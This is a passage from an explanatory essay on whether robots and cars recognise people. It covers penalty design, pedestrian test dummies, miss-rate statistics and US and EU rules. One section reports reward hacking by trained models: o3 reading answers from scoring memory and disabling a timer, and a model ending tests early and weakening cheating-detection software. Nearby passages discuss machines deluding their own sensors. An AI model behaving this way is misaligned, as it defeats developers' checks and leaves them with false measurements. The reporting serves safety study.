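Soares suggests returning to the original labelled examples to work out what they refer to in the new model. He thinks the general problem needs new ideas, but a forklift's developer can do a simple version by running old pictures of wheelchair users through the new program and attaching the penalty to whichever category it puts them in. This works for changes that somebody notices. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong contrasts a car painted a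 new colour, which is obviously still a car, with extreme changes of model where the right answer is unclear.

A machine could also ask its operators whether something is human. Taylor (2016) describes how to train systems to report cases that their training data leave undecided as an open research problem. Soares points out that such a system might spend two weeks asking about wind and altitude before asking whether a human-shaped thing needs a brain to count as human.

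### Charging for harm the machine did not recognise

For the delivery robot, the simplest remedy is to base the penalty on a record that the robot does not control. A contact sensor in the bumper, a camera on the courtyard wall or a hospital report can show that somebody was hit, however the robot's program classified them. This is easy in a simulator, which already contains the position of every simulated person.

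Such a record also gives the robot a reason to look. Suppose it gains a free view of the courtyard before it chooses, recognises 99 per cent of the people there and has no false alarms. Its average losses per trip are:

| Behaviour | Penalty only for people it recognises | Penalty for everyone it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, and detours if it recognises someone | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Always takes the detour | 1 | 1 |
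| Looks away and drives on | 0 | 5 |

Under the first rule, looking away is still narrowly the best choice. Under the second it is the worst, and looking scores 0.90 points a trip better than always taking the detour. In this example, looking beats driving without looking once the outside record includes more than 1 per cent of collisions, because looking loses so few points. Without the advance view, the record would have to include more than 20 per cent before the robot did better by taking the detour.

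These percentages assume that the robot cannot affect the record. If it learned which courtyards have no wall camera, it could drive blind in those. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* examines a more general form of this problem, in which a predicted future looks good to the people checking it but is actually bad. The report did not find a training method that solves the problem in every case, and the remaining obstacle was the mismatch between human and machine concepts.

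A designer can instead penalise expected harm when the robot makes its decision. Driving blind through the courtyard would then lose it 0.05 × 100, or 5 points, even on days when the courtyard was empty. The 5 per cent must come from an independent count of people in the courtyard. If the robot supplied its own estimate, training could reward it for lowering the estimate to 0.5 per cent, which would bring the expected penalty back to 0.5 points. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I uses a similar outside standard when it protects those who "should be recognized" as out of the fight.

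Theorists have studied the same incentive in machines that can tamper with their own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses the "delusion box", a device invented by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets a machine replace its observations with any others. The robots in *The Naked Sun* had to be deceived by somebody else, but a machine with this box could deceive itself. Ring and Orseau argued that a machine that maximises an observed reward will use the box to show itself the highest reward.

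Hibbard's remedy is to base the score on the state of the world that the machine infers from its observations and actions. In his example, the machine scores 1 point for matching a hidden variable, which it has to work out from two others it can observe. The variables follow a regular sequence, with a 1 per cent chance of a break at each step. If the machine covers its sensors, it can rely on memory for a while, but after 69 steps there is only about a 50 per cent chance that the sequence is unbroken. Covering the sensors would make its guesses worse and lower its expected score, so it leaves them uncovered.

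*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a machine has a strong incentive to delude itself if it is scored on its reward signal, but none if it is scored only on the inner state of the world.

Hibbard supports his result with two worked examples, not a general proof, and the result depends on the world being hard to predict. If the sequence had no random breaks, a machine that had learned it could stop observing without lowering its score. His machine also has to match a description such as "a person" to something in the model it has learned. It may fail if it finds no match, and if it picks the wrong match, it will carefully observe something that doesn't fit the description.

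### What trained systems have exploited

AI models exploit gaps between a score and what their developers meant it to measure, a behaviour called reward hacking. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described clear cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When it asked OpenAI's model o3 to speed up a program, the model found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and disabled the function that timed the program. METR found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on one set of research tasks but in under 1 per cent on a larger, more varied set, probably partly because the model could read the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether such a solution was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times.

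Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved badly in other situations. It sometimes cheated by ending a test program early with a signal that everything had passed. When researchers asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken that software in 12 per cent of runs.

In both cases, a trained system raised its score by interfering with the measurement, as the delivery robot does when it turns its camera away. But these were programming tasks and did not involve recognising people. The agents that broke into real systems during the hacking exercises of 2026 are not an example either, because nobody had trained them with a penalty for harming people they recognised. There seems to be no published case of a robot or car that learned to overlook people because it scored better that way.

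Some existing records would give a machine an incentive not to recognise people if its penalties were calculated from them. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, its program had labelled her a bicycle. Under a penalty calculated from that label, the program would not have been penalised for hitting a human.

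## Testing whether a machine recognises people

A tester who knows who is in front of a machine can count the people it misses, whatever the machine's own program records. But testers usually may not drive a car at a real pedestrian to see whether it stops, so ordinary tests use a mannequin. *A Generalised Approach to Active Pedestrian Safety Testing* (Doric, 2017) reproduces a photograph of a rare exception, in which ADAC, a German motoring club, tried out emergency braking on a stuntman.

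A car on a test track must therefore stop for a mannequin, even though a machine in a clothes shop has no need to. A car that uses a thermal camera and ignores figures no warmer than the road might brake for every pedestrian in light clothes, yet fail the test by driving into an unheated dummy. A car that has learned what the dummies look like is more dangerous, because it would pass the test but might still fail to recognise people.

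In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust fully only while one was running. Nobody seems to have accused a manufacturer of cheating this way with pedestrian dummies, but a system could become tuned to the dummies by accident. A developer who practises on a track films the same few dummies thousands of times. If those images enter the training data, the network may learn the dummy's black top and stiff arms as signs of a person.

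A tester can check for this by parking the car, asking volunteers to stand where the dummy stood, and comparing the detector's scores. If the dummy scores well above people of the same size, the braking test probably overstates how well the car protects people.

### What a test dummy copies

ISO 19206-2 (*Road vehicles*, 2018), the international standard for pedestrian dummies, describes only two bodies. A dummy has to resemble a person only to the kinds of sensor its maker intends it for.

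| Trait | What the standard specifies | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A man of average size walking, or a child of 6 or 7 running | Toddlers, wheelchair users, anyone lying down |
| Clothing | A long-sleeved top and trousers that do not reflect light, preferably a black T-shirt and blue jeans | Long coats, skirts, reflective strips |
| Gait | Legs that move as a real pedestrian's do, if they move at all | Arm movement, which is optional |
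| Radar | A reflection comparable to that of a real person of the same size | People pushing bicycles or trolleys |
| Heat | Nothing compulsory | Warmth, which dummies in common use in 2018 did not imitate |

The standard does not distinguish men from women, on the grounds that a safety system should not rely on a pedestrian's sex.

A laboratory measures how strongly real people reflect radar waves and uses the results to set an upper and a lower limit for the test dummy's reflection.

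A test dummy must also move realistically, because a radar measures speed from the change in its echo's frequency. This shift equals twice the speed divided by the wavelength. At 77 GHz, a person walking towards the car at 1.4 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 720 hertz. The foot on the ground causes no shift, while the foot swinging forward at perhaps 4 metres per second shifts it by about 2,050 hertz. This spread of shifts, called the micro-Doppler effect, helps a program distinguish a walking person from a rolling bin. A dummy with moving legs must produce a similar spread, and it must not appear to levitate or move its legs without moving forward.

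The platform that carries the dummy should be nearly invisible to the car's sensors. ISO recommends colouring it like the road and covering the mounting with radar-absorbing material. When Michigan students designed a walking mannequin, their sponsors worried that a support beam would interfere with the sensors. The students suggested hiding the beam with special materials, but the sponsors replied that the choice of material should not favour one manufacturer's technology over another's (Crane, Gable and colleagues, 2015, *Mechanized Pedestrian for Automated Vehicle Development*).

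Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, found that the strength of radar reflections from purpose-built mannequins varied moderately between test sessions. They drove a robotic cart with two car radars towards a new adult mannequin and a new child mannequin in several sessions. Metal reflectors measured with the same equipment gave consistent results, so the team attributed the variation to the mannequins. The adult mannequin's reflections varied most when it faced towards or away from the radar.

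This variation makes comparisons less fair, because two cars tested a week apart may have faced slightly different dummies. It does not make the dummies unrealistic, since real people vary too. The dummies stood still with their leg motors off, so the study does not show how consistently they imitate walking.

### Simple crossings and missing toddlers

Even a realistic dummy may not move the way pedestrians do. In the 2017 tests by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, an adult dummy crossed at a right angle or walked along the road, and a child dummy ran out from behind a parked vehicle. Doric cites research in which only 35 per cent of pedestrians crossed in a straight line, while the rest followed more complex paths. According to Doric, the tests also took place in dry weather and good daylight. Euro NCAP has since added tests in the dark.

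His answer was a dummy based on recordings of human movement. It has air-driven artificial muscles and can change speed and direction. It suits developers who want to test whether a program predicts when someone is about to turn. A ratings body has more reason to keep the movement simple, because it has to repeat the same test with every car.

Test dummies for younger children arrived late. *Road vehicles* (2025), a technical specification ISO released in August 2025, covers infant and toddler dummies. Work on a new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* standard for adults and older children began in October 2024. Neither document will automatically change American tests, because US regulations name the 2018 edition, as the copy published by CustomsMobile shows.

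### Planning the encounters

A deployer has to test more kinds of people than the standard dummies represent. The list should come from the place where the machine will work, including people who are not supposed to be there. For a delivery robot on a pavement, it might start like this:

| What to vary | Cases to include |
|---|---|
| Body | Toddler, older child, short adult, tall adult, wheelchair user, person with an artificial leg |
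| Posture | Upright, bent over, crawling, lying |
| Clothing | Dark, light, reflective strips, thick coat, large load in front of the body |
| Movement | Still, crossing, turning back, running, rolling backwards |
| View | Open, half hidden, stepping out from behind something |
| Light and weather | Day, night, low sun, rain, fog |

The table allows 9,000 combinations, although some are impossible. A tester who cannot try them all can cover every feasible pair of entries, such as "toddler" and "fog", at least once in only a few dozen combinations. These could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, so the tester should add combinations that resemble known accidents.

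Real people should take part in tests wherever they can do so safely. They can walk in front of a parked machine, or behind a barrier while it drives past, and the tester can record when the machine's program would have braked. This avoids relying on a dummy to test detection, but a dummy is still needed to test whether the whole machine stops in time.

The choice of volunteers matters. Phil Pettitt, then chief executive of the British test organisation innovITS, said he had seen developers walk in front of their own cars. In The Engineer's *Engineers verify pedestrian detection systems in vehicles*, he objected that this tests the cars on only one kind of person, "essentially young engineers".

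His team also used high-speed video to measure positions independently of the car. In his example, the systems in two vehicles both gave the distance between the vehicles as 3 metres when it was 2.5. Without an outside measurement, a tester could mistake such an error for a correct result.

### Counting misses per encounter

A deployer needs to know the share of encounters in which the machine fails to recognise a person in time, but developers often report the share of images in which a detector misses a person. An encounter starts when somebody could first come into the machine's path and ends when the machine has stopped or passed. If the program does not respond while the machine can still stop, the tester should count a miss, even if the program recognises the person afterwards.

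Suppose a car's camera takes 50 images as the car approaches a pedestrian, and the car must begin braking by the 20th image to stop in time. One detector finds the pedestrian in images 1 to 30 and another in images 21 to 50. Each misses the pedestrian in 40 per cent of the images, but only the first gives the car time to stop.

Counting images also gives too much weight to people who are easy to see. If nine people each appear in 1,000 images and the detector always finds them, while a child runs past in 10 images and the detector never does, it fails in 0.1 per cent of images but misses 10 per cent of people. *Performance Evaluation of Human Detection Systems for Robot Safety* (Shackleford, Cheok and colleagues, 2016) describes measures that NIST researchers developed to assess how well such systems detect and track people near industrial robots, so that users could judge whether the protection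 was sufficient.

The results should list the number of encounters and misses for each group, starting with the worst group. Among 20 groups, one will often look worst by chance, so the tester should repeat the trials for that group before attributing the result to the detector. The tester should also run trials without people under the same conditions to count false alarms.

### Losing sight of somebody

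Both the Tempe and the San Francisco crashes involved a program that detected a person and then lost her or her path. A test in which the dummy stays in plain view until the car stops would not reveal this weakness. The tester should also interrupt the view deliberately:

- A person walks behind a pillar and stays there.
- A person walks behind a van and comes out on the other side.
- Somebody covers one sensor for a second during the approach.
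- A dummy falls in front of the bumper and disappears beneath the sensors' view.

In each case, the tester notes how long the program keeps the person in its records, how quickly it finds them again and whether the machine enters the space where they could be. In the last case, the machine should stay where it is, whether or not it finds the dummy again.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a machine has no misses in n independent encounters. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^n. The usual standard of 95 per cent confidence rules out any miss rate that would produce the result less than 5 per cent of the time:

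(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for small p

If a machine recognises the person in every one of n independent encounters, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is no more than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A machine that misses no one in 300 encounters could therefore still have a miss rate of up to 1 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs 3 million encounters without a miss, which would take more than 28 years at one encounter every five minutes, day and night.

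A test that allows some misses needs more trials:

| Misses found | Highest compatible miss rate | Trials to show less than 1 in 100 | Trials to show less than 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10.5 million |

A test that allows no misses can be short, but it can also reject good machines. Suppose a deployer wants a miss rate below 1 per cent in each of 20 groups and runs 300 encounters per group. A machine that misses only one person in 10,000 would still have about a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one person in the 6,000 encounters and failing the test.

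Repeating a failed test can make a machine look more reliable than it is. A machine with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. If its maker can run the test 14 times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting no misses rises to about 50 per cent. The tester should therefore fix the number of encounters and the permitted misses in advance, and publish every attempt.

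The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the machine will have in use. Three million runs at one dummy in a black T-shirt would show very precisely how the car treats that dummy, but would provide hardly any evidence about how it treats a woman in a sari, because whatever makes a detector miss her would be absent from every run.

### Failure rates per hour

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, uses a different measure, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The lowest performance level, a, allows between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Level d allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, or at most about one dangerous failure in a million hours, and level e is ten times stricter than d.

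Engineers calculate these figures from the failure rates of components, the arrangement of backup channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, rather than by running a machine for millions of hours. This method works for a relay that wears out or a sensor that loses power. But it misses cases where the camera and its computer are working properly and the neural network still labels a crouching worker as a pallet.

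A failure rate per hour also takes no account of how many people the machine meets. To convert a miss rate into misses per hour, one has to multiply it by the number of encounters:

misses per hour = misses per encounter × encounters per hour

If a forklift has to stop for 10 people an hour, limiting misses to one in a million hours requires a miss rate of one in 10 million encounters. A tester would need 30 million encounters without a miss to show that by trials alone. In a warehouse where the forklift meets one person a week, the same miss rate would produce about 1,700 times fewer misses per hour.

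A dead sensor can miss everyone until somebody repairs it or the system detects the fault and stops, while a network may miss one worker in a strange posture and recognise the next. A certificate for performance level d is good evidence that the stop signal will reach the brakes, but a buyer still needs separate miss rates for the people who will be near the machine.

### The American rule on braking for pedestrians

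The United States has a rule that requires cars to recognise pedestrians, but it does not yet bind carmakers. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), issued by the federal road safety agency NHTSA, set out the standard, FMVSS 127. It requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians and to avoid hitting a dummy in specified tests, in daylight and in the dark. Testing in the dark matters because that is when 77 per cent of American pedestrian deaths occur. NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers braking for vehicles ahead, would save at least 362 lives a year.

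NHTSA said it limits test speeds mainly because the dummies can withstand impacts only up to a certain speed. The braking system must also work at higher speeds, but NHTSA does not test this. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, supported the broader requirement but warned that performance is only presumed without a dedicated test. It cited untested hazards such as cyclists and vehicles at unusual angles.

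Manufacturers objected that detection becomes harder with speed. Honda explained that a faster car has to detect people from farther away, where they cover fewer pixels, so the program is more likely to mistake one object for another and brake unnecessarily. The rule includes tests for false activation, but these cannot cover every shadow and guardrail on real roads.

The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records that NHTSA corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian but rejected many other requests from manufacturers. In January 2025 an industry group challenged the automatic braking rule in court. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

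On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which 2025 model-year cars struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes the extension as decided, but the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

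The test results partly support both sides, since they are evidence that many manufacturers are not ready and that buyers cannot assume a car with automatic braking will detect a pedestrian at night. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency says that keeping the deadline could force manufacturers to withdraw cars from sale. A later deadline avoids that, but more cars would not have to meet the standard.

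Buyers have little official information in the meantime. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian braking to its star ratings until the 2027 model year, after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures. NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary evaluation programme for driverless cars but withdrew the plan in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

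### Learned detectors, European machines and humanoids

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally. A PAS is a specification that ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. ISO/PAS 8800 has manufacturers set safety requirements for each AI component, check whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and document why the remaining errors are acceptable. It doesn't set an acceptable miss rate for pedestrians, so two manufacturers could follow it and accept different rates.

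The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a driverless mobile machine either to work in an enclosed zone with guards, where it does not need to recognise people, or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby.

The regulation is stricter about safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which an independent body must assess before sale. The phrase clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether it covers a network that finished learning before delivery, although such a network can miss people in the same way.

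The existing rules are hard to apply to humanoid robots because many of these robots cannot safely switch off. A robot arm stops safely when it loses power, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person it stopped for. In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until such a standard is in force, a tester should measure each encounter until the robot is stable, with a dummy placed where it might fall.

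### Can simulation or fleet mileage replace trials?

The distance that road testing would require is a strong argument for simulation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. In 2019 drivers in the United States killed 6,272 pedestrians over about 3.3 trillion miles, so showing the same for pedestrian deaths alone would take about 1.6 billion miles without one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that cars are safe enough before they go on sale, and that developers need other methods.

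A simulator can run millions of encounters without risk, and it contains the true position of every simulated person. It can also concentrate on rare events. Suppose a child runs out in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the program misses 20 of 10,000 simulated children. Those misses add 0.002 × 0.00001, or two in 100 million, to the overall miss rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that a related method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

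However, the result depends on the assumed frequency. If children run out ten times as often near a school, the contribution is ten times as large. More importantly for recognition, a detector may respond differently to a real child than to a computer-generated image of one. Three million encounters generated from 50 body models are closer to a test with 50 people than to one with 3 million. Simulation gives more convincing evidence about what happens after recognition, such as whether the car brakes hard enough for a person at a known position.

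A developer can check the simulator by repeating some of its encounters on a track. But even if the simulated and track results agree in all 300 of them, by the 3/n rule they could still disagree in up to 1 per cent of others, which is too many to support a claim of one miss in a million. Doric sensibly proposes using software to vary the conditions and tests of complete vehicles to repeat selected cases.

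Fleet driving data don't depend on drawings or dummies, because cars in traffic encounter real toddlers, real wheelchairs and clothes that no tester would have thought of. This is why the comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers was persuasive about injuries. However, its 56.7 million miles were far too few to show much about pedestrian deaths. Even with no such deaths, they could have shown only that the rate was below about 28 times the national figure for 2019.

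A fleet's records also omit people whom the cars missed and did not hit. A second detector can help estimate how many there were. Suppose the car's own program finds 900 people on a route, a separate detector finds 800, and 750 people are found by both. If the two detectors miss people independently, the total is about 900 × 800 / 750, or 960. The program has therefore missed about 60 people, including 10 whom neither detector found. If both tend to miss people in dark coats, the true total is higher.

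Developers change their software often, which weakens the evidence from past mileage. A fleet may have driven 100 million miles with last year's program and none with this month's. The developer can run old recordings through the new version, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, and check which people it detects. But the recordings show how people moved around a car driven by the old program. If the new program brakes later, a pedestrian who walked safely past the car in the recording might have had to jump aside.
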